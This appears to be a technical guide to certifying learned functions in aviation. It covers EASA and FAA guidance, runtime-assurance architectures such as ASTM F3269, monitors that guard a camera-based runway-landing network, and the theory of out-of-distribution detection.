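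Under the proposal, EASA may also allow a reduction of one assurance level for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary of the proposal's opening chapters. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system's level could fall below a set minimum.

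If the summary is right, this reduction would depend on the benefit to operations rather than on independence, which is the basis in ARP4754. It would not help a camera landing system whose wrong guidance is catastrophic. It might lower a learned function whose worst effect is hazardous from level B to level C, which would put it within the limit in Issue 02. It is unclear from the summary whether Issue 03 keeps that limit, so an applicant has to check EASA's text.

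*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* includes two other ideas relevant to monitors. EASA would let a system run in "shadow operations" to collect data from real flights without affecting them, which would suit an autoencoder that only records. Where no person is watching, an independent oversight system could do so instead. That system would act as a monitor, so its developers would face the same question of whether it may be a learned model.

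### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the agency wants to use its existing methods wherever they work, begin with functions of low criticality, and learn from real projects before it writes general guidance. It distinguishes a learned model, which stays fixed after approval, from a learning model, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will be for fixed models only, so a detector that adjusted its criteria for a normal image during flight would not qualify.

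Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one example of an agreed method, from Collins Aerospace. Collins had a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and replaced its slow calculation with a small neural network. The function is at assurance level D because the pilots decide whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The network had to meet its assurance level in full even though it was only part of a larger program.

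The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but getting a runway detector through would be much harder. The altitude network imitates a calculation, so engineers can check its output against the right answer for any input. They have no such calculation to tell them whether a camera image is too strange to trust.

The FAA has also told manufacturers which properties of a trained model it wants evidence for. The first two columns below follow the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the third applies each property to a runway detector.

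| Property | Meaning | For a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | How often it accepts and rejects the images it should |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it does with fog, glare or snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | The rates of missed detections and false alarms |
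| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How far the test images support those rates |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes with a small change in the input | Whether a slight change in brightness pushes the score across the threshold |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the data include the strange images it must reject |

Behaviour and data completeness are hard to establish for an out-of-distribution detector. The runway network's domain excludes fog, which is part of what the detector is meant to flag. If engineers give the detector the same domain as the network, everything it is meant to flag falls outside that domain, and its reaction to fog counts as unintended behaviour. They could widen the detector's domain to include any unfamiliar image, but they would then need data to cover it, and nobody can collect examples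 of everything unfamiliar.

The engineers could limit the credit they claim for the detector to conditions they can name and collect data on, such as haze, low sun and sensor noise. That claim is easier to support, but it leaves out the conditions they did not anticipate, which are much of the reason for having the detector.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering another route, based on three Overarching Properties, for software that the existing standards do not suit. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm. An applicant would use evidence to argue that the product has each property, instead of working through a fixed list of objectives.

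In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings, and neural networks that estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The team analysed failures of the whole system, its perception subsystems and the networks, and placed a requirement on the flight management system that receives the result.

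Level A in the title is an assumption that Paul and colleagues chose so that their arguments would face a demanding case, after an earlier study at level D. When they scored possible examples, they gave safety criticality a weight of 1, the maturity of the verification evidence a weight of 0, and the complexity of the AI and the ease of publishing weights of 9 each. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report states that it is not FAA policy, and an applicant cannot cite it as permission to use a neural network at level A.

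Two of the examples that Paul and colleagues passed over were learned monitors. In each, a model would monitor a battery and switch to another power source if its output indicated that the battery was failing. They chose the runway system based on complexity, whether an implementation already existed, and whether the work could be published. Their study therefore examines a function guarded by a monitor, and somebody still has to work out the assurance argument for a learned monitor.

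Intent is the hardest property to establish for the monitor. The engineers can define its behaviour exactly as "reject every image that scores above 0.045", but the aircraft needs a monitor that rejects dangerous runway positions. The hazy and low-sun images showed that these are different. To establish intent, the engineers would have to show that the score tracks danger closely enough in the conditions where the aircraft will fly.

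Engineers can more easily show that a monitor is correct if correctness means only that the aircraft's computer calculates the score as specified and applies the right threshold. If the definition also includes a detection rate, they have to list the foreseeable conditions and show that the rate holds under them. That is hard to do for a monitor meant to detect unforeseen conditions.

For innocuity, the engineers must consider what unintended behaviour the autoencoder has learned in training. For example, it might score every pale concrete runway as strange because most of the training images showed dark asphalt. The engineers cannot find such behaviour by reading the weights, so they would have to look for it in tests and then show that the aircraft can tolerate the go-arounds it causes, including those close to the ground.

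### Two industry standards

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it would sit between ARP4754 and the existing standards for software and hardware, and would cover requirements, data, model design, verification and implementation. The first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance for A and B.

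In 2025 the committee planned to publish the standard in mid-2026. An applicant should confirm whether it has been published, and should not treat a draft as settled. Even after publication, the FAA and EASA must each recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA thought it gave too much weight to the development process and too little to evaluating the finished model. A detector team that follows the standard fully may still have to give the FAA evidence for the six properties in the table above.

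ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance, an architecture that combines a trusted monitor, a switch and a backup. EASA did not recognise the standard in 2021, according to *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. EASA's later documents give little sign that this has changed. F3269 is not among the supporting standards listed in the 2022 special condition. EASA names ARP4754B and ARP4761 for allocating assurance levels in airborne systems in Issue 02.

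Bezzecchi and colleagues, who compare the two authorities, do not mention F3269 either, although they include runtime monitors among the methods under study as possible means of compliance. An applicant can use F3269 as design guidance, but to use it as a means of compliance with either authority, the applicant needs that authority's agreement for the project.

### What to settle before design starts

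EASA recommends early technical exchanges between authorities and applicants to avoid surprises late in certification. These exchanges do not bind anyone, so an applicant should get the answers that the design depends on into a review item or issue paper. For the runway monitor, the questions would be these:

1. Does the monitor count as machine learning? The image detector with four fitted limits is a borderline case, because the limits come from data but a person can read the rule. If the authority treats it as ordinary software, the level C ceiling does not apply.
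2. Where does each constituent end? The answer decides whether the network and the monitor can have different levels, and which processing they may share.
3. Is the training supervised? Under Issue 02, an autoencoder that EASA considers unsupervised cannot go above level D, however well it performs.
4. Can the pilots really intervene? EASA puts an automatic landing that the pilots oversee and can override in its Level 2, which Issue 02 covers. (These numbered levels describe the division of authority between people and machines, and are separate from assurance levels A to E.) At 30 feet in fog, the pilots may have no means of judging the guidance. The authority may then regard the system as Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover.
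5. Which errors must the monitor catch, and what evidence will count? The applicant should agree on the conditions to test, the source of the images and the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms before anyone sees the results.
6. What counts as a change? A new threshold, a retrained network or a different processor could each reopen the approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that, under EASA's approach, a change of computing platform calls for an analysis of which objectives the applicant has to meet again.
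7. Will the other authority accept the same evidence? An aircraft for sale on both sides of the Atlantic needs both approvals. EASA may ask mainly about the learning process and the FAA mainly about the finished model, so the team should plan to collect both kinds of evidence from the first training run. It cannot easily reconstruct the history of a dataset two years later.

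## How far a simple monitor can guard a learned function

The limits that authorities place on learned items do not apply to a monitor made only of written rules. Engineers can develop such a monitor to level A with the ordinary standards, so it makes sense to check first whether written rules are enough. The monitor needs a rule that separates the network's dangerous outputs from its harmless ones, and a safe action for the aircraft to take when the rule rejects an output.

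*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can watch: the network's inputs, its internal values, its outputs and the state of the whole aircraft. Rules about the aircraft's state are often the easiest to write, because the danger is the same whatever caused it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor can detect such a dive from the aircraft's position, its speed and a terrain map, without any information about the pilot.

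### The architecture of ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes runtime assurance in general terms. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit crewed ones. An applicant needs the authority's agreement to use it. Its architecture has four assured parts surrounding a guarded function that is not itself assured.

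| Part | What it does | What the engineer must show | In the runway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks untrusted data before the other parts use them | Bad data cannot corrupt the other parts | Flags runway positions that are late or impossible |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which output to use | It reacts early enough for the recovery to work | Compares the network's position with satellite navigation |
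| Switch | Passes on the selected output | It always passes on the right one | Connects the autopilot to the network or the backup |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | It works wherever the network may be in control | Flies a go-around |

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, give all four parts the assurance level of the function they guard. This is the inheritance rule, and it holds under the same conditions as before.

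Four good parts can still leave some situations unprotected. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore require two things at every operating point: a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe from there. If the monitors cover the sets of operating points M₁, M₂ and so on, and the recovery functions cover R₁, R₂ and so on, the whole system covers

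C = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

If the intended operation extends beyond C, the designers must add a monitor or a recovery function, or forbid operation outside C. For instance, a monitor that uses a satellite comparison might cover the whole approach, while a go-around is safe only down to 100 feet. C then ends at 100 feet, and a better monitor would not extend it.

The monitor also has to act before the aircraft is in danger. ASTM distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor triggers. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline, and a wrong position estimate makes it drift sideways at 2 metres per second. The aircraft drifts 1 metre in the half second the monitor takes to confirm the problem, then another 3 metres while the recovery function brings the drift steadily to zero over three seconds. If the measured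 position may also be wrong by 2 metres, the threshold can be no more than 15 − 1 − 3 − 2 = 9 metres from the centreline. The standard leaves this calculation to the designer.

ASTM also notes that a manufacturer can update the untrusted function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, because the safety argument depends on the parts around it. An autoencoder trained on the network's images would not have this benefit, since it would probably need retraining whenever the network was trained on new images.

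### The taxiing demonstrator

Cofer and his team at Collins Aerospace built this architecture around a network that steers an aircraft on the ground, using camera images to estimate the position of the runway or taxiway centreline. The team wanted the aircraft to stay on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. According to Assured Autonomy, the US defence research programme that supported the work, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

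The safety monitors estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, without using the network:

- **The GPS monitor** adds up the aircraft's movements from the velocity that GPS reports. The system prefers this estimate when it is available.
- **The computer vision monitor** finds the centreline with classical edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and its estimate can also reset the GPS position.
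- **The inertial monitor** works from measured acceleration. The system uses it only if both other monitors are unavailable, and starts it from their last good estimate.

The resets matter because small errors accumulate. If the measured velocity is wrong by a constant 0.1 metres per second, the position is wrong by 6 metres after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 60², or 18 metres, in the same time. The inertial monitor can therefore bridge only short gaps between resets.

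A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager considers the aircraft's current position and where it would stop, and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Cofer's team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they behave as specified.

SLOW gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from half that speed. If it is pointing 5 degrees off the centreline, it moves about 2.2 metres sideways while stopping from the higher speed and 0.5 metres from the lower. Slowing down can therefore make a full stop unnecessary.

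The demonstrator also has a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that arranges its codes to follow a normal distribution. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe one that they tried in a taxiing prototype. It scores the code and not the quality of the rebuilt image. For a code with κ values z₁ to z_κ, the confidence is

conf(z) = (e^(−z₁²/2) × … × e^(−z_κ²/2))^(1/κ).

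The score is 1 if every value in the code is 0, about 0.61 if every value is 1 and about 0.14 if every value is 2. Byun and Rayadurgam looked at examples from a normal stretch of runway, the end of the runway, an area with skid marks and the runway's edge. Scenes that were more common in the training data tended to score higher. A low score could therefore simply mean that the aircraft had reached the end of the runway, which happens in normal operation.

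Accounts of the autoencoder's role differ. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the joint report of EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), lists an out-of-distribution image among the reasons for stopping the aircraft, along with a large deviation and a strong disagreement between the network and the classical vision algorithm. In Cofer's slides, the autoencoder instead helps the system return to normal after a temporary SLOW or HALT. Either way, Cofer's team called it "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it for safety. If it wrongly allowed the network to resume, the other monitors could still stop the aircraft.

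To test the system, the team deliberately trained two networks badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and the other learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both runs. In the second, they issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, describes the demonstration as a success in simulation.

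The slides do not report the number of runs or the rates of unnecessary stops and missed deviations, so the results show only that the architecture can work. Both defects also involved lighting, which does not affect GPS. A loss of GPS in the same afternoon light would have been a harder test, because the classical vision algorithm also depends on the camera. Taxiing is also a favourable case, since the monitor needs to check only one distance and the aircraft can usually stop.

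### A network with a table behind it

Some designs check neither the network's output nor the state of the aircraft. One is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a table, using a few numbers such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. According to Pagetti (2023), 45 neural networks can replace the table and cut the memory needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. However, the networks do not reproduce every part of the table well.

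Damour and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), look for a safe way to compress the system's table that an authority could certify. Their hybrid design uses neural networks where engineers have established before flight that the networks agree with the table, and keeps the table's entries for the remaining inputs. In flight, a written rule only has to check which region the current inputs fall in and choose the network or the table.

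The memory saving depends on how much the engineers can verify. If they had to keep a tenth of the table, the system would still need about 400 megabytes, more than 100 times as much as the networks alone.

The hybrid works because the table already contains an acceptable answer for every input and the inputs are few enough to divide into regions. The runway network has neither advantage. Nobody has a table of correct runway positions for all possible images, and Cima and colleagues point out that a colour image of only 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The hybrid also does not lower the network's assurance level.

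### Monitoring the operating conditions

Even without a table of right answers, engineers can check whether the network is operating in the conditions they designed it for. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, flew a monitor of this kind on a small six-rotor drone (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). The drone stood in for an air taxi, and its network used a downward-facing camera to detect people on the landing site.

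The operational design domain (ODD) monitor had four sub-monitors:

| Sub-monitor | Limit | Why it matters to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 to 50 metres above the ground | People look smaller from higher up |
| Velocity | Up to 10 metres per second | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10 degrees either way | People look different from the side |
| Geofence | Inside a set area of the airfield | The background stays familiar |

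All four checks apply written rules to measured quantities. For instance, the altitude check subtracts the terrain height on a stored map from the drone's GPS altitude. A separate image monitor used fitted limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, the same four properties as in Dario and colleagues' detector.

The team recorded 6,993 images on 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all the labelled images, the network had a precision of 0.74 (the share of its detections that were real) and a recall of 0.51 (the share of mannequins it found). For images inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

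The monitor removed many images that the network handled badly, but the size of the improvement depends on the choice of flights, because six of the 12 deliberately broke at least one limit. More importantly for safety, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD. The monitor accepts those images because the height, speed, angle and place are all within limits, so an air taxi that relied on this monitor alone could land on somebody.

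For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, while its lowest value on untaped flights inside the ODD was 0.1, so one simple limit could have separated the two sets of images. The team chose the properties after interviewing experts in environment perception, and the first three alone would not have revealed the blur.

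The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and the design relies on a human pilot as the fallback. Torens and colleagues also criticise F3269 for giving little guidance on how its architecture fits with ARP4754A, so a team that follows the standard still has to allocate levels separately.

### Objections from EASA and Daedalean

Cima and colleagues agree that runtime assurance can be a valid solution where it is possible, but they doubt that it can be a general alternative to assuring the network itself. They were writing about the 2017 edition of F3269, though most of their criticism also applies to the current edition.

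Their first doubt is about the recovery action, which may be the hardest part of the operation. A fairly simple controller can brake a taxiing aircraft to a standstill, but a runway may be a dangerous place to stop, and a sudden stop also affects other airlines and air traffic control. Cofer's SLOW command is a partial answer. The coverage test of Nagarajan and colleagues also requires designers to look for places with no safe recovery, but its only remedy for a gap they cannot close is to forbid operation there. That remedy would not work for a landing system, which has to operate through the last 100 feet.

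The monitor may also have to be as complex as the function it guards. Cofer raises the same problem in his slides. Schweiger and colleagues cite an earlier report that recommends certified backup controllers only where a traditional algorithm exists for the problem and can reliably judge the learned component. Fenn and colleagues add that a range check may not be enough to tell whether an output is safe, and that each extra check makes the monitor harder to verify. Cima and colleagues conclude that, past a certain point, putting the complexity into the guarded function would probably make the system more reliable.

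This objection is strongest if the monitor has to answer the same question from the same data. The taxiing monitors avoid the problem by using different data. Using GPS to measure how far an aircraft has moved sideways is much easier than finding a painted line in a picture. But no receiver or chart will show a vehicle that has just driven onto the runway, and Cima and colleagues use runway incursions as one of their examples.

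Even a perfect monitor would not make the network reliable. If the network gives a wrong position on one approach in 20, the monitor turns a possible accident into a go-around on one approach in 20, which no airline would accept. The switch can also introduce unexpected behaviour, so engineers have to analyse the combined system rather than add up the guarantees of its parts.

Cima and colleagues would instead keep the learned part small, for example by using the network only to process single images and ordinary tracking algorithms to follow movement over time. They would apply learning assurance to the network and treat an out-of-distribution detector as an essential part of the system. The network, tracker and detector together would then have a high assurance level that no outside monitor could reduce. Daedalean developed such networks, so it had a commercial interest in this approach.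 But EASA's later guidance currently stops at level C for learned items, which is too low for the camera landing.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar argue in *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2020) that a separate monitor with simpler sensing will usually perceive the surroundings less well than the primary system, so when the two disagree, the monitor may be wrong. They consider ordinary monitors suitable for checking whether an action is safe given the system's model of its surroundings. The main task is then to show that the model is accurate. To do this, they propose using the model to predict what the sensors should report next. A small difference between the prediction and the sensor readings supports the model, while a large one points to a sensing error or a real change in the surroundings.

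In the landing example, the system would predict where the runway should appear in the next image from the runway's last position and the aircraft's motion. This would catch a network that jumped from the runway to a road. It would not help if the network had mistaken a taxiway for the runway in the first image and kept tracking it, because every later prediction would match the network's output. Something independent of the camera would still have to confirm that the first detection was the runway.

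### What simple checks catch during a landing

Two kinds of simple check can guard the runway network. A geometry check tests whether the reported runway is physically plausible. For example, it can use the aircraft's height and the runway's angle below the horizon to calculate how far away the runway is, and then how wide it should appear. With a suitable camera, a 45-metre-wide runway might span 60 pixels at 1,500 metres, so a strip only 30 pixels wide at that distance must be something else. The check can also reject positions that change faster than the aircraft can move. A position check compares the network's answer with one from satellite navigation and an airport chart.

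The position check needs a limit, and a limit of 100 metres proved far too wide in the earlier example. It is possible to calculate how narrow the limit can be. Let eₙ be the largest sideways error that the network makes when it is working normally, and eᵣ the largest error of the reference. The two can differ by eₙ + eᵣ when nothing is wrong, so a smaller limit would cause false alarms. With the limit at that value, the worst error that can get through is

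eₙ + eᵣ + eᵣ = eₙ + 2eᵣ,

because the reference may be wrong in the same direction as the network and hide part of its error. The check is good enough if this is no more than m, the largest error in the runway position that the aircraft can tolerate.

Half of a 45-metre runway is 22.5 metres. If the wheels extend 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft and the autopilot may stray by 3 metres, m is 14.5 metres. With a normal network error of 3 metres and a reference error of 5 metres, the limit is 8 metres and the worst undetected error is 13 metres. This is less than m, so the aircraft stays on the runway. If the reference error were one metre larger, the worst undetected error would be 15 metres, and a wheel could leave the pavement without the monitor detecting the error.

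Using the first set of figures, the two checks would handle some typical errors as follows:

| What goes wrong | Geometry check | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| The position jumps 50 metres between two images | Catches it | Catches it |
| The network chooses a road half as wide as the runway, 300 metres away | Catches it | Catches it |
| The network chooses a parallel taxiway of the same width, 150 metres away | Lets it through | Catches it |
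| The position drifts slowly until it is wrong by 20 metres | Lets it through | Catches it |
| The position drifts slowly until it is wrong by 10 metres | Lets it through | May let it through, but the aircraft stays on the runway |
| The position is correct, but a vehicle is on the runway | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The geometry check is useful but cannot support the safety argument alone. The position check catches every sideways error in the table that could take the aircraft off the runway. A similar check would have to cover height and distance along the runway.

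This calculation covers one moment at a time, while an aircraft reacts to a series of positions. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a more thorough method, in which engineers analyse a model of the whole system to find the conditions the network's outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe, then use those conditions as the monitor's rules.

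If satellite navigation is good enough to check the network, then in some projects the aircraft should simply follow satellite navigation instead. The camera may still be worth having because it is more accurate, or because the aircraft needs two independent sources before it may land. With this check in place, however, the aircraft cannot use the camera to land without a satellite signal, because the check has no reference position and the aircraft has to go around. A manufacturer that wants the camera for airports with poor satellite reception therefore cannot rely on this check.

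### When there is no safe fallback

Close to the ground, where a go-around may no longer be safe, the system needs another way to finish the landing. It could use an inertial system, like the monitor in the taxiing demonstrator. If the position check accepts the network's position at 200 feet, the inertial system could start from that position and guide the aircraft for a short time without the camera.

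At a typical descent rate, an airliner reaches the ground from 200 feet in about 17 seconds. With the sensor errors from the taxiing example, the inertial position would drift by about 3 metres in that time. If the starting position was wrong by 5 metres, the total error would be about 8 metres, which is within the 14.5-metre margin. But the aircraft still has to steer along the runway after touchdown. If that took another 35 seconds, the total error would grow to about 24 metres, and the aircraft could run off the side.

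The inertial fallback would therefore work for the last part of the descent if another assured source supplied the height. The landing roll would need something else, such as a pilot who can see the runway. In thick fog the pilot may not see it, so the manufacturer would have to either install a second guidance source that keeps working through the landing roll or prohibit landings in those conditions.

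### Deciding whether simple rules are enough

A simple monitor is sufficient if its rules, using data from assured sources, reject every output that could cause the failure condition, and if the aircraft has a safe recovery wherever the network may be in control. If the monitor compares outputs with a reference, the first condition requires eₙ + 2eᵣ ≤ m. The monitor must also interrupt rarely enough for the operation to be practical. If these conditions hold, a learned detector needs no safety credit, and the manufacturer can leave it out or use it only to collect data.

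Simple rules cannot detect a danger that is visible only in the data the network interprets. In the landing example, such dangers include a vehicle on the runway and, when the satellite signal is missing, any wrong position. The manufacturer can give that part of the task to a pilot or another sensor, such as a radar. It can also propose a learned monitor for these dangers, but only at a level that the authority accepts.

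Without a safe fallback, neither a simple nor a learned monitor can justify a lower assurance level for the network, because detecting an error does not land the aircraft safely. The manufacturer has to restrict the operation, add a second source of guidance, or assure the network to the full level of the landing function, which nobody yet knows how to do at level A.

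## Writing a requirement that a learned detector can be checked against

When a manufacturer proposes a learned monitor for dangers that simple rules cannot detect, its engineers must first write down what the monitor has to do. Verification starts from that requirement because testers must know in advance whether the monitor should accept or reject each image, and engineers will later have to trace the monitor's code back to the requirement. Hodge and colleagues say that engineers should work out how each component could contribute to a hazard and derive its safety requirements from that.

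The requirement "The monitor shall detect out-of-distribution inputs" does not specify which inputs the monitor should reject. For example, if the training images show dry runways at midday and a few at sunset, a tester cannot use this requirement to decide whether the monitor should reject a picture of a wet runway at dusk.

### Why "out of distribution" has no boundary

The training distribution is an imagined source that could keep producing images like the training images forever. Engineers never see this source. Dario and colleagues had 6,410 training images of 22 runways in their runway experiment, and countless different sources could have produced them. "Out of distribution" means everything that source would not produce, from a runway in slightly hazier air to a photograph of a cat.

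*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty using small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. As the images were brightened in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images leave the distribution, since the network still classified about four in five correctly after the first. Human judgement doesn't settle this, because the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong.

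Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating held-back test images as in distribution and images from another dataset as out of distribution. A detector that scores well on this test can tell the two collections apart, but an assessor still doesn't know how it would treat an image of a wet runway at dusk.

### What a passed test proves

Engineers can make the question more manageable by reducing each image to a few numbers. Cima and colleagues write X for the operational space, meaning all the images the camera may receive and how likely each is. A function π turns an image into a short summary, such as its brightness and contrast, and the summaries form a smaller space F = π(X). If a dataset D is an independent sample from X, then its summaries are an independent sample from F:

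D ~ X ⇒ π(D) ~ F.

Therefore, if the summaries have the wrong distribution, the dataset does too. For example, if a tenth of the planned landings take place near sunset, a large dataset with no images that dark does not represent the operation.

Passing the test does not prove that an input is in distribution, because very different images can have the same summary. For example, turning a runway image upside down leaves its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges unchanged. The detector of Dario and colleagues uses only these four properties, so it would accept the upside-down image whenever it accepted the original. Failing the test is evidence that an input is out of distribution, but not proof, because engineers estimate the limits from samples and some ordinary images fall outside them.

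A richer summary leaves fewer such gaps, but engineers may understand it less well. With brightness, they know which values are possible and roughly how often each should occur. An autoencoder's code can preserve much more of the image, and the reconstruction error on test images gives some idea of how much. But Cima and colleagues point out that it may be hard to work out which codes are possible and how they should be distributed.

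They also warn against measuring images after the system has adjusted them. If the system brightens every dark image to a standard level, a brightness check on the result will always pass, even though the brightened image may contain less detail than one taken in good light. The requirement should therefore specify that brightness is measured on the raw image.

### When a detector can learn the difference

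A better training method might seem to remove the need for a boundary. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any method could be guaranteed to work. For a monitor that only accepts or rejects, their setting is as follows:

- Familiar inputs come from a distribution D_in and unfamiliar ones from D_out. In service, an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar.
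- A training method A receives a sample S of n familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones. It chooses a rule h from a set of rules H.
- The rule's risk is R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h), where R_in measures how often it rejects familiar inputs and R_out how often it accepts unfamiliar ones.

Detection is learnable over a collection of possible pairs (D_in, D_out) if some method A satisfies, for every pair and every α,

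E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

Here inf R(h) is the lowest risk that the rules in H can reach or approach. Given enough familiar examples, the method must find a rule nearly as good as the best one in H, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can do this if the collection includes every possible pair, unless all the rules in H make the same decisions. The cause is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose hazy images make up 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Accepting them all adds 0.4α to the risk, while rejecting them all adds 0.1(1 − α), so rejection is better only if α is above 0.2. The method cannot determine α or the 40% from the training sample, so it has no basis for choosing.

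They express this as a necessary condition for learning:

inf R(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h).

A single rule must be able to do about as well on each of the two kinds of input as the best rule specialised for that kind. When the two kinds overlap, a single rule generally cannot do this.

Even without overlap, detection is impossible if H can reject any given input, contains rules that accept an unlimited number of inputs, and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is normally an advantage in ordinary supervised learning.

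Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. In a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that a lack of overlap is not enough to make learning possible, even if H contains every possible rule and the number of examples is not limited in advance. Both groups also found extra assumptions that do make learning possible. The last column applies these assumptions to runway images.

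| Assumption | Result | For runway images |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, and a finite number of possible inputs | Learnable if H is rich enough | Digital images meet it, but the number of possible 512 by 512 colour images has about 1.9 million digits |
| A finite number of possible D_in and, for each, one rule that is nearly the best at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting those from every allowed D_out | Learnable | Engineers must say which unfamiliar inputs they allow for |
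| A gap wider than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable, with a known limit on the examples needed if the familiar inputs also lie in a region of limited size | Haze thickens gradually and leaves no gap |
| No overlap, and a probability density that cannot change too abruptly | As for the gap | Samples alone cannot confirm it |

If there is a gap, one method that follows from Garov and Chaudhuri's work is to accept an image if it lies within τ of a training image and reject it otherwise. This method never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms decrease as training images fill the familiar region. But filling a region of width R in n dimensions can take on the order of (R/τ)ⁿ images. If R is ten times τ, that is about 10,000 images for four image properties. For the 786,432 numbers in a colour image, filling the region would be infeasible unless real images occupy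 a small part of that space. Cima and colleagues think they do, but say this part is difficult to characterise.

None of these theorems rules out a detector that reliably recognises heavy sensor noise. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties. The impossibility results apply to a requirement that covers every unfamiliar input, as "detect out-of-distribution inputs" does, so a requirement that can be met has to limit the inputs it covers.

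### Familiar images that go wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some dangerous outputs. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the inputs for which it gives the right answer. If Ω(x) is the right answer for input x, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A safety monitor should reject whatever lies outside this scope, but unfamiliar inputs can lie inside it and familiar ones outside.

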